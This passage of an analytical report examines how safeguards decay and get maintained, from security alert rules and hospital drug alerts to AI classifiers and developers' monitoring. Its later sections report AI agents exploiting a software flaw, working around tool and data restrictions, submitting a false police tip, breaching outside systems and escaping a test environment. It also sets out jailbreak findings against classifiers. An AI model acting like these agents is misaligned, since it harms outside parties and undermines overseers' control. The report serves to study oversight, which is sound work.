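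Only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, but many of the others were not errors. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and another 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches an event that has a legitimate explanation. Despite their number, the alerts provided no way to detect four of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The data came from a single research facility with an unusually open network, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

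Benign triggers are probably common in AI safeguards too. A filter that flags the shop's pest-control customers for asking about rat poison may be working as designed. Retraining may not help much, because a poisoner could send the same words. The deployer may have to give the filter more context, such as what the customer has ordered.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security practitioners and interviews with 21 from seven security operations centers. The title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the center's alarms were false but that staff still had to look at them. The researchers concluded that most of these were "benign triggers", alarms set off by legitimate activity. In another interview, a manager described a customer that sold a product called a "drop table", apparently a folding side table. Attackers use a database command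 with the same name to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The manager thought the rule was poor but said the center couldn't turn it off.

Ignoring an alarm can be expensive. In 2013, attackers installed software on the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' credit card data. A $1.6 million detection tool that Target had bought months earlier spotted it. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. The tool could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues explain that most security operations centers avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made staff distrust their tools. The same distrust may explain what happened at Target, though the case alone can't establish this.

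Hospitals provide better measurements of how often people dismiss warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn of an allergy, a dangerous combination or a wrong dose, and the doctor can usually override the warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts.

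A high override rate can reflect sound judgment by doctors. Depending on the study, pharmacists and other experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. The range was 63.4% to 100% for allergy warnings and 0% to 95% for warnings about drug combinations. All five studies that looked at harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

An AI deployer can record how often reviewers dismiss alerts in each category and have someone recheck a sample of the dismissals. If reviewers dismiss 95% of the alerts about self-harm and nearly all of those dismissals are correct, the filter needs tuning. If many of the dismissals are wrong, the problem is with the reviewing.

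Override rates can also rise over time. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that doctors at two large academic medical centers overrode 83.3% of allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. One explanation is alert fatigue, which the review defines as responding less to a type of alert after repeated exposure to it. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, overriding can become such a habit that clinicians overlook true alerts. But the rate would also have risen if the software had started producing more irrelevant warnings.

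*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* describes a different explanation, cognitive overload, in which people receive more information than they have time to deal with. If that is the problem, hiring more reviewers should help. But if reviewers stop paying attention because the alerts are repetitive, new reviewers will eventually do the same, and the deployer would do better to spend the money on reducing false alarms.

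### Rules that staff loosen or switch off

Staff see a noisy rule's alerts every day, but they may never learn about an attack it missed. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 people who write or manage intrusion-detection rules at nine organizations. All 17 judged a rule by how many alerts it raised, and 16 by how many of those were false. Only three named missed attacks as a main concern, and one of them worked in incident response and had to deal with the consequences. Another interviewee said the team would turn off a rule that "doesn't let us sleep at night".

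Some of these organizations bought their rules from a vendor. Editing a noisy rule was no use because the vendor's next update would undo the change, and they considered it too expensive to adjust thousands of rules one at a time. They could only tolerate the noise or switch rules off and lose the protection. Other organizations had less drastic options. One could set an individual rule to raise an alert instead of blocking traffic, and another had stopped blocking altogether, partly because false alarms were cutting off legitimate traffic.

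*Ruling the Rules* (Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán, 2022) shows the effect of these habits on 130,000 rules that a security company used to monitor hundreds of networks. Over nine years the rules raised 62 million alerts, of which analysts thought 1.2% worth investigating. 672 rules, or 0.5%, produced 80% of the alerts, and only 89 of those 672 ever contributed to an investigation. A company in this position could remove much of the noise by adjusting a few hundred rules.

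The company's staff said they updated rules when they had no other work planned or when a rule raised too many alerts. Rules written by the company that had caused at least one false investigation were updated an average of 1.7 times, compared with 0.9 times for those whose investigations had all been genuine. This doesn't prove that false alarms prompted the updates, because a rule that raises many alerts has more chances to cause a false investigation and may get more attention anyway. But the updates did tend to reduce alerts. In a sample of 50 updates, 36% made a rule narrower and only 10% made one broader.

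Staff can also leave a noisy rule running but stop responding to its alerts. At the center described in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), about 9,000 of 290,000 rules were informational, some because they raised so many false alarms. Analysts used these rules only when searching for threats or investigating another alert.

Narrowing a rule is often a sensible response to false alarms, but few people later check whether the change still makes sense. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules that many organizations copy. They wrote a program to find exclusions, which are conditions that stop a rule from raising an alert. By its count, maintainers had added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrawn them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83%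 of the additions that the program had identified there.

The paper suggests that exclusions last because people review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that might have prompted a review. This fits the finding that 76% of removals happened within a year, while somebody might still remember the reason for the exclusion. However, the researchers did not ask maintainers why they acted. Exclusions lasted about as long on rules that were the only protection against a technique as on rules with backups, but the first group had only 71 exclusions, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

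One rule in the collection looks for programs that load a Windows component often used by ransomware. In October 2022 its maintainers excluded everything in the standard Program Files folders and told users in a comment to replace this with the specific programs they needed. The exclusion was still there three and a half years later. It may do no harm on many networks, since an attacker needs special privileges to write to those folders. Other exclusions are easier to exploit. An ordinary program could match 64.1% of the exclusions based on file locations just by using a suitable file name.

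An AI deployer could create a similar gap. If the household-goods shop's filter kept flagging complaints about leaking bleach, an engineer might exempt every message that contained an order number. An attacker could then get past the filter by typing one. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend giving each exclusion a review date and starting the reviews with those that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy. In their data, these made up only 12.3% of the exclusions based on file locations.

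### A formula for the retuning interval

Deployers could avoid many of these problems by retuning on a schedule instead of waiting for complaints. Retuning too often wastes money, while retuning too rarely lets through attacks that an up-to-date safeguard would have caught. A simple formula finds the interval with the lowest total cost. It needs four inputs:

- c, the cost of one retune
- A, the number of attacks that arrive each month
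- h, the average harm from each miss
- r, the amount by which the miss rate rises each month after a retune

After t months, the miss rate is rt higher than it was immediately after the retune. The safeguard therefore misses an extra Art attacks a month, which do Ahrt of harm. If the deployer retunes every T months, this extra harm rises steadily from zero to AhrT a month, so it averages AhrT/2. The retuning itself costs c/T a month. The total monthly cost is:

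c/T + AhrT/2

A longer interval reduces the cost of retuning and increases the harm. To find the minimum, set the derivative, −c/T² + Ahr/2, equal to zero. This gives:

T = √(2c / (Ahr))

At that interval, the deployer spends exactly as much on retuning as the extra misses cost.

Suppose that a retune costs $20,000, that 1,000 attacks arrive each month and that each missed attack does $2,000 of harm. These three figures are invented. The fourth, r = 0.0059, comes from spreading the decline measured in JailbreaksOverTime evenly over nine months, or 0.59 percentage points a month. The best interval between retunes is then about 1.8 months. The table shows monthly costs, rounded to the nearest $100.

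| Interval between retunes | Retuning | Harm from extra misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20,000 | $5,900 | $25,900 |
| 1.84 months (lowest cost) | $10,900 | $10,900 | $21,700 |
| 3.7 months | $5,400 | $21,800 | $27,200 |
| 9 months | $2,200 | $53,100 | $55,300 |

A deployer doesn't need precise inputs to use the formula. An interval twice as long as the best one raises the total cost by only 25%. The formula takes a square root, so a deployer would have to underestimate the harm from each miss by a factor of four to choose an interval that long. But waiting nine months to retune costs about two and a half times the minimum.

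The best interval varies greatly between deployers. The service with a million requests a day receives about 3,000 attacks a month, so with the other inputs unchanged it should retune every 1.1 months. A museum chatbot might receive five attacks a month that do $50 of harm each. The formula then gives an interval of about 14 years, so in practice the museum shouldn't schedule $20,000 retunes.

Cheaper retuning is valuable partly because it makes more frequent retuning worthwhile. If automatic retraining reduced the cost of a retune from $20,000 to $2,000, the best interval in the main example would fall to about 18 days and the total monthly cost to $6,900.

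The formula leaves out false alarms, which can also increase between retunes. If the service in the main example handled 30 million harmless requests a month, a monthly rise of 0.01 percentage points in its false alarm rate would add 3,000 alerts. Reviewing them at $3.33 each would cost $10,000, nearly as much as the $11,800 of harm from the additional misses caused by a month's drift. Including both costs would shorten the best interval from 1.8 months to about 1.4.

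### When outsiders bear most of the harm

These calculations count all the harm, but a firm may count only its own losses, as in the earlier example of the shop's tuning budget. If a criminal gets past the filter on a firm's chatbot and uses the chatbot to write fraudulent emails, the victims may be people who have never heard of the firm.

Suppose the firm bears $200 of the $2,000 in harm from each miss. Using $200 in the formula gives a retuning interval of 5.8 months. The table compares the monthly costs of this interval with those of the interval that is best for everyone combined.

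| | Retune every 1.84 months | Retune every 5.82 months |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's spending on retuning | $10,900 | $3,400 |
| Firm's share of the harm | $1,100 | $3,400 |
| Firm's total cost | $11,900 | $6,900 |
| Harm to outsiders | $9,800 | $30,900 |
| Total cost to everyone | $21,700 | $37,800 |

Waiting longer saves the firm about $5,100 a month and costs outsiders about $21,100. At the firm's chosen interval, another dollar spent on retuning would prevent about $10 of harm, only $1 of which would fall on the firm. The managers have correctly chosen the interval that is best for the firm, so better information about the safeguard would not change their decision. Managers who also underestimate the value of prevention would wait even longer.

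A firm's choice would improve considerably even if it bore only part of the harm. If legal liability or contracts made it responsible for half, it would retune every 2.6 months, and the total cost to everyone would be about $23,000 a month, only 6% above the minimum.

The one-tenth share is illustrative, and a firm's true share could be much larger. A widely reported failure might drive away so many customers that the firm loses more than the direct victims do. The firm could then have a reason of its own to retune more often than the rate the formula gives. But this depends on people learning about the failure and tracing it to the firm, which is much more likely with an offensive chatbot reply than with a fraudulent email that a chatbot helped write.

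Vendors that supply safeguards can also leave outsiders to deal with the errors. Vermeer and colleagues concluded from their interviews that vendors of intrusion-detection rules use broad coverage to signal quality, while their customers pay to deal with the resulting false alarms. A company that sells AI filters might similarly be tempted to advertise a high catch rate and leave deployers to handle the complaints. Deployers can at least see false alarms and switch vendors, whereas a third party harmed by a missed attack usually can't put similar pressure on the firm that missed it.

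### When drift is not steady

The formula assumes that the miss rate rises by the same amount every month, but the JailbreaksOverTime results suggest that it rose faster at first. A steady increase from 0.2% to 5.5% would have averaged about 2.9%, but the unretrained filter missed 4.2% of attacks over the nine months. This inference assumes that the attacks were spread fairly evenly over that period.

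One curve that fits these figures has the miss rate increasing by 5.4 × (1 − e^(−0.41t)) percentage points after t months. The miss rate initially rises by about 2.2 points a month, nearly four times the steady rate, and eventually levels off. With the other inputs unchanged, the best retuning interval falls from 1.8 months to 1.1, and the minimum cost rises to about $39,000 a month. A deployer that followed the simple formula and retuned every 1.8 months would pay about 10% more than necessary. Two measurements can't establish the shape of the curve, and this calculation assumes that performance declines just as rapidly after every retune.

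Intrusion-detection rules show a similar pattern, but it is harder to interpret. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer and colleagues found that the security company's newest rules led to the most investigations per week. Investigations fell within several weeks and then leveled off. The rules may have become less effective as attackers changed their methods, or the attacks may have become rarer as the company's clients fixed the weaknesses attackers were exploiting.

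A model update can also raise the miss rate suddenly. If the rate rose by 10 percentage points overnight, the service with 1,000 attacks a month would suffer an extra $200,000 of harm a month, or about $6,700 a day. Three days of delay would cost as much as a retune. The deployer should keep a regular schedule for gradual drift, but retune immediately if its test after an update shows such a jump.

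False alarms can also increase suddenly. In a sample of 50 of the security company's noisiest rules, 28% had been quiet until a single event triggered them, in some cases thousands of times in a day. A deployer that waited for its next scheduled retune could leave reviewers with more alerts than they can handle for weeks. It could instead set a daily alert limit for each rule and have an engineer investigate whenever a rule exceeds it.

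Drift may cause more harm than the formula predicts if attackers notice that a filter has weakened and send more attacks. The miss rate and the number of attacks then rise together, so the deployer should retune sooner. The average harm from a miss is also hard to estimate when most misses cause no harm and a few are disastrous. If one miss in 1,000 causes a $2 million loss and the rest cause none, the average is $2,000, but a deployer that has recorded only 50 misses will probably not have seen such a loss.

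Deployers can replace the illustrative drift rate with one from their own tests. If a filter missed 10% of fresh attacks immediately after a retune and 13% three months later, the miss rate rose by about one percentage point a month, so r is 0.01. An estimate from a few hundred attacks could easily be off by a factor of two. If drift is steady, an error of that size would raise the total cost by only about 6%, so a rough estimate is enough to set a schedule.

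## Upkeep at the companies that build AI models

A deployer can set its own thresholds and test its own filter, but it relies on the developer to retrain classifiers and retest models. Anthropic and OpenAI's publications about this work show one large improvement and several lapses. The lapses involved AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software and websites, and many happened during the companies' own tests. The lapses are therefore better evidence about how developers monitor their own models than about the filters they supply to customers.

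### Commitments after release

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous abilities they test for and how they will respond if a model has them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of 12 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. All 12 include protections for models in use, but a company could install such protections and then neglect them.

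Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its protections against chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Anthropic also promises to keep looking for weaknesses by paying people to attack its systems and by studying what real attackers do. The policy is voluntary, and version 3.4 took effect in July.

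It is hard to check whether a company has kept this promise, because measured robustness depends on the attacks used in the test. Suppose the old classifier missed 1% of attacks when it was new and misses 10% of today's. A replacement that misses 5% of today's attacks is more robust than the old classifier is now, but it misses five times the share that the old one missed when new. The policy's wording allows either comparison. Anthropic adds that it can't guarantee results against attackers who keep adapting.

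The policy also sets times for new assessments.

| When | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Every three to six months | A Risk Report covering all its publicly released models and how effective their safeguards are |
| On releasing a significantly more capable model | An analysis of that model's risks |
| Within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks | An analysis of that model's risks |
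| When its practices depart from the last Risk Report | A record of noteworthy changes, usually in the next report |
| About once a year | An outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures |

Changes to Anthropic's models trigger additional analyses between its regular Risk Reports. A new kind of attack that weakens an existing classifier does not trigger one, although the next Risk Report should cover it. The annual review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published every report on time without testing any classifiers.

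Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals, partly to create pressure for work that needs several teams and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". It describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

Anthropic has loosened some of its commitments. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if only careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

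Anthropic made a smaller change in 2024. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests of its models' capabilities three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The delay probably did no harm, and the longer interval may have been the right choice if good tests take a long time. But anyone using a developer's record of compliance to judge its upkeep should check whether the deadlines have moved.

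OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*. The company will not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adds a second set of practices for models covered by European law.

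OpenAI has described its ongoing checks in more detail since the summer of 2026. *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides them into fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and deliberate attempts to expose bad behavior. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company tests its monitors on recorded incidents and audits current traffic, so it has both fixed and fresh tests.

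OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, arguing that developers should have to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. That would prompt a new assessment well before release, but OpenAI presents its guidelines as early and the full standard as a goal.

### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has also published measurements of a safeguard it has kept improving. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written set of categories of harmful and permitted content. When the policy changes or a new threat appears, staff can revise the categories and generate new examples without waiting to collect and label real ones.

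*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first system added 23% to the cost of computing and refused 0.38% of live requests, which limited its practical use. Further testing revealed two kinds of attack that could get past it.

Anthropic's researchers made two main changes. Their new classifier evaluates an answer together with the request that produced it, whereas the old output classifier evaluated the answer alone. They also added a detector that uses very little compute to check every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the more compute-intensive classifier. The table compares the resulting system with the previous generation as Cunningham and colleagues tested it.

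| | Previous generation | January 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the safeguard (previous generation = 100) | 100 | 3.5 |
| Live requests refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Test queries from paid attackers | 695,000 | 198,000 |
| Serious weaknesses found | 13 | 1 |
| Serious weaknesses per 100,000 queries | 1.9 | 0.5 |

The new system reduced computation by a factor of about 29 compared with the previous generation. The paper's headline figure of 40 compares it with an intermediate version that used 50% more computation than the previous generation. If the previous generation in the table added the same 23% to computation as the first published system, the new one adds about 0.8%.

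At a service with a million requests a day, the new system would refuse 500, compared with 730 before the latest redesign and 3,800 under the first published system. Most of the reduction therefore came before the latest redesign. These figures are upper limits on wrongful refusals, since some of the refused requests were presumably harmful. The new system's figure comes from a month-long trial on live traffic, run alongside the product.

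The evidence on robustness is weaker than it appears in the table. A serious weakness here means an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. If both systems were equally easy to break, and every query had the same small chance of success, a gap at least this favorable to the new system would occur about 15% of the time. Four of the 13 earlier attacks worked on all eight questions and no attack on the new system did, but at the earlier rate, 198,000 queries would have produced only about one such attack.

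There is better evidence that judging answers in context helped. Cunningham and colleagues tested three versions that did this, and attackers found eight serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries. By the same rough calculation, an advantage this large over the previous generation would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The comparison is still imperfect because the classifiers protected different models and Anthropic changed the questions and the attackers' rewards between rounds. Experts working outside the reward program also found universal jailbreaks for one of the three versions, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

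The new system is cheaper to run but may need more maintenance. Its first-stage detector reads the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. Earlier studies by Duan and by Shire and Kim found that such detectors can fail when the underlying model changes, so Anthropic will have to retest the detector, and probably retrain it, for each new model.

The paper compares successive designs, so it is stronger evidence of investment in redesign than of routine upkeep. In 2024, Anthropic planned to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, outside testers and past incidents. A record of those smaller updates and their effects would show more directly how well the company maintains a classifier between redesigns.

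### Lapses disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models taking actions they should not have taken on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, and worked around restrictions on data and on one of their own tools. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

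On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false police tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages when it reached a page about the murder. It wrote in the tip form that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Staff had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not ruled out submitting forms.

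Anthropic says its Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The delay may have come from slow monitoring, if Anthropic took most of that time to notice the tip, or from its procedure for reporting incidents, if it noticed quickly but waited to tell the police.

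More serious incidents had come to light over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic had turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so isolation from the internet was an important remaining protection.

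Anthropic found three of the four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its models had done. The search missed a group of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while preparing records for METR, and then found the fourth case, which had gone undetected since January.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring about the transcripts it covered, although the software or Claude may have missed some incidents.

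Anthropic has since made several repairs. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects a model trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts an employee. A review of recent tests found more incorrect settings that models had made use of, but none had led to a break-in outside the test environment. By the time it published its October report, Anthropic had also turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, according to Bot Mutiny.

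OpenAI also had serious incidents. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). As with the police tip, the delay could reflect slow detection, slow reporting or both. Outside testers also found that OpenAI was not monitoring some of its training runs, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

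OpenAI made its largest changes after an unreleased model got out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, sets out tighter security for research systems and wider monitoring of the reasoning that models write down as they work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

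At both companies, many of the repairs followed incidents, as also happens in other fields. The companies may have done earlier work that drew less notice, since routine repairs attract less attention than those made after a break-in. Anthropic, for example, had already been working on its classifiers for more than a year.

### Releases and training that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also delayed products for safety reasons. In September 2026, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases.

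OpenAI had already slowed its training. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for models intended for release, and an open-ended hold on the largest planned training run. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also shifting resources towards safety.

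These decisions suggest that OpenAI will sometimes accept substantial losses for the sake of safety. A delayed release gives competitors time to catch up, and computers reserved for a paused run may be expensive to leave idle or move to other work. But a company could be strict about releases and still assign too few people to maintaining the safeguards on models already in use, including retesting last year's filters.

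### Three explanations for the lapses

Some of the lapses probably resulted from underinvestment. Staff could have added a one-line instruction against submitting forms, and checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet should cost far less than investigating a break-in afterwards.

That conclusion is easier to reach with hindsight. Before July, the missing rule about forms was one of many possible gaps, and closing all of them would have cost much more than closing that one. The recorded harm was also small in several cases. The argument for having spent more depends largely on the harm a similar failure could have caused, such as detectives investigating an innocent person.

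Another explanation is that the companies spent more on upkeep, but their models and their models' uses grew faster. Even a very low failure rate can produce several incidents when there are hundreds of millions of transcripts to monitor. OpenAI's decision to slow its training supports this explanation, because the company would have had less reason to slow down if it believed its safeguards were keeping up.

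Growth in the models' abilities can't explain everything. The Philadelphia tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic was already using as the basis for a classifier in December 2025. The tip probably resulted more from letting a model operate freely on random websites than from a sudden advance in its abilities. Growth also doesn't rule out underinvestment. If a developer's agents do ten times as much work and its monitoring budget only doubles, an extra dollar of monitoring may be worth more than before.

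The number of disclosures could also have risen because developers got better at finding old faults. This clearly explains why the January incident appeared in August, but the fault was real, and monitoring missed it for seven months. If better detection were the main reason for the rise, the much larger search might also have found many more old incidents, but it found none as serious as the four already known.

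OpenAI's actions suggest that its safeguards had fallen behind its models. Anthropic's incorrect settings and incomplete first search look more like the result of missed routine checks, and a modest amount of extra work might have caught them. Both judgments are tentative because the companies have disclosed individual cases without the totals needed to calculate rates. The disclosures also don't establish that these two companies are worse than their competitors, since a developer that searches less or publishes less will appear to have fewer lapses.

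### Figures that would separate the explanations

Suppose a developer found four incidents in 2025 and 20 in 2026. The invented figures below show how each explanation could produce the same increase.

| | 2025 | 2026, spending fell | 2026, use outgrew spending | 2026, detection improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks performed by agents | 10 million | 10 million | 50 million | 10 million |
| Upkeep staff | 20 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
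| Incidents found that year | 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Incidents the 2026 monitor finds in the 2025 records | | 4 | 4 | 20 |

If detection improved, running the new monitor on the old records finds 20 incidents in 2025 as well. If use outgrew spending, the rate stays at 0.4 incidents per million tasks, but staffing falls from 2 to 0.6 people per million tasks. If spending fell while use stayed the same, the incident rate rises fivefold.

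A developer would therefore need to publish four figures for each year: the amount of work its agents did, the share of that work that monitors covered, spending or staffing for upkeep, and the number of incidents. It should count incidents by the date they happened as well as the date it found them. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that a developer can apply a new detection method to old records if it has kept them.

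These figures would still not identify a company that had always spent too little. To check for that, the developer could run a trial. Suppose it spent $50,000 to double human review on a random tenth of its agents' tasks for a year. If the extra review prevented two incidents that would each have done $100,000 of harm, the benefit would be four times the cost, and the developer should consider extending the extra review to the other tasks.

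Published information about actual spending is incomplete. Anthropic's policy makes one official responsible for making sure it has enough resources, but it sets no budget or number of staff for upkeep. The constitutional classifiers paper has 29 authors, and it credits 14 people with work on infrastructure and one with supporting the monitoring of classifiers in live traffic. These numbers don't show how much time each person spent on the project or who maintains the system now.

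OpenAI's 20% overhead is more informative, but it measures the cost of running monitors rather than the cost of testing and adjusting them. One can fall while the other rises. Anthropic reduced the computation its classifiers needed by more than 96% through an expensive redesign, so someone who looked only at the running cost could have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was investing less in its safeguards.

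## Upkeep in companies and hospitals that use AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of their own lapses, but few deployers do, so most of the evidence about deployers comes from workshops, surveys and hospitals. Hospitals are the best-measured case. They report in a national survey whether they check their predictive models, and researchers have traced faults in hospital software through years of records. This evidence applies to safeguards on language models by analogy. Like a filter, a model that flags patients at risk of sepsis produces a score, needs a threshold, and can stop working when something around it changes.

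### Obstacles that practitioners describe

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring AI systems after they go into use. About 200 outside experts took part, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) sorts their comments and excerpts from 87 papers by theme. The report covers all kinds of monitoring, not only safeguards.

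Several participants said thorough monitoring is expensive, especially if people have to review the results. Some organizations may skip it for this reason. Participants also found it hard to hire qualified people or train existing staff. One warned that an organization with too few experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident.

Others described competitive pressure, saying that AI companies want to "move fast and break things" even where mistakes have serious consequences, and that customers have little incentive to pay extra for monitoring. Participants also struggled to keep up with vendors' frequent releases. When a vendor adds a feature to a product a company already uses, the company must make sure that its monitoring covers the feature and its policies allow it. For example, a household-goods shop could end up with an unmonitored voice channel without deciding to launch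 one.

Many teams also lack the labeled data they need to measure a miss rate. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that such labels are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. Some participants asked whether anyone had measured performance at the start to provide a baseline for later tests.

Only some of these obstacles suggest underinvestment. Customers' reluctance to pay may, if the monitoring mostly protects other people, but high cost alone does not. Without enough labeled data, managers can't estimate how much harm another dollar would prevent, so it is hard to tell whether they are spending too little.

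Rao and colleagues recorded practitioners' views but did not measure how common each problem is. The participants were also unusual, because companies that have never monitored their chatbots are unlikely to send anyone to a workshop on monitoring. The report is therefore a better guide to what hinders organizations that try to monitor their systems than to why others never start.

### What rollback rates can show

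Sinch, a company that sells communications services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries. According to its *Early findings from 2,500+ enterprise leaders* (2026), 74% had to roll back an AI agent that communicated with customers because of a "governance failure". Among those with fully mature guardrails, 81% had to do so.

Better detection can raise the number of rollbacks, just as it can raise the number of lapses a developer discloses, so a higher rollback rate doesn't necessarily mean that guardrails don't help. A company with better monitoring may withdraw more agents and still expose its customers to fewer faults. The table shows how this could happen, using invented numbers of faulty agents. It assumes that each company has one agent and that half of the companies have mature guardrails, in which case the other half would need a rollback rate of 67% to make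 the overall rate 74%.

| Per 100 companies | Mature guardrails | Less mature guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a serious fault | 85 | 95 |
| Faulty agents rolled back | 81 | 67 |
| Faulty agents still serving customers | 4 | 28 |

Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, prefers this explanation. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* quotes him saying that the most advanced organizations are "seeing failures sooner".

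The same figures could have other explanations. The survey counted companies that had ever rolled back an agent, so companies with more agents had more chances to be counted. If each agent had a 30% chance of being withdrawn, 76% of companies with four agents would have rolled one back, compared with 83% of companies with five. The regional results in Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) fit this explanation. Asia-Pacific companies led in both deployment and rollbacks, with 83% having withdrawn an agent, compared with 63% in North America. Some companies may also have built mature guardrails because an earlier agent failed and had to be rolled back.

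To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to know how many agents each company ran, when it installed its guardrails, and how many customers each faulty agent reached before the company withdrew it. If companies with mature guardrails typically stopped a faulty agent after 100 conversations and other companies did so only after 10,000, that would be strong evidence of better detection.

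Companies' self-assessments are a poor substitute for such figures. In the survey, 90% of decision-makers were confident in their AI readiness, but rollback rates were about the same regardless of how ready they felt. If respondents also rated the maturity of their own guardrails, those ratings may be equally uninformative.

Sinch sells communications infrastructure, so it also had an interest in the results. It found that satisfaction with such infrastructure predicted successful deployment better than spending or mature governance did. But companies whose agents work well may be happier with their infrastructure whatever the reason for their success.

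According to the University of Georgia, the survey found that engineering teams spend most of their time building and maintaining safety infrastructure. This appears to count against widespread underinvestment, but the finding doesn't separate building from maintenance, so it doesn't show how much time teams spend on guardrails that are already installed.

### Hospitals that check their models

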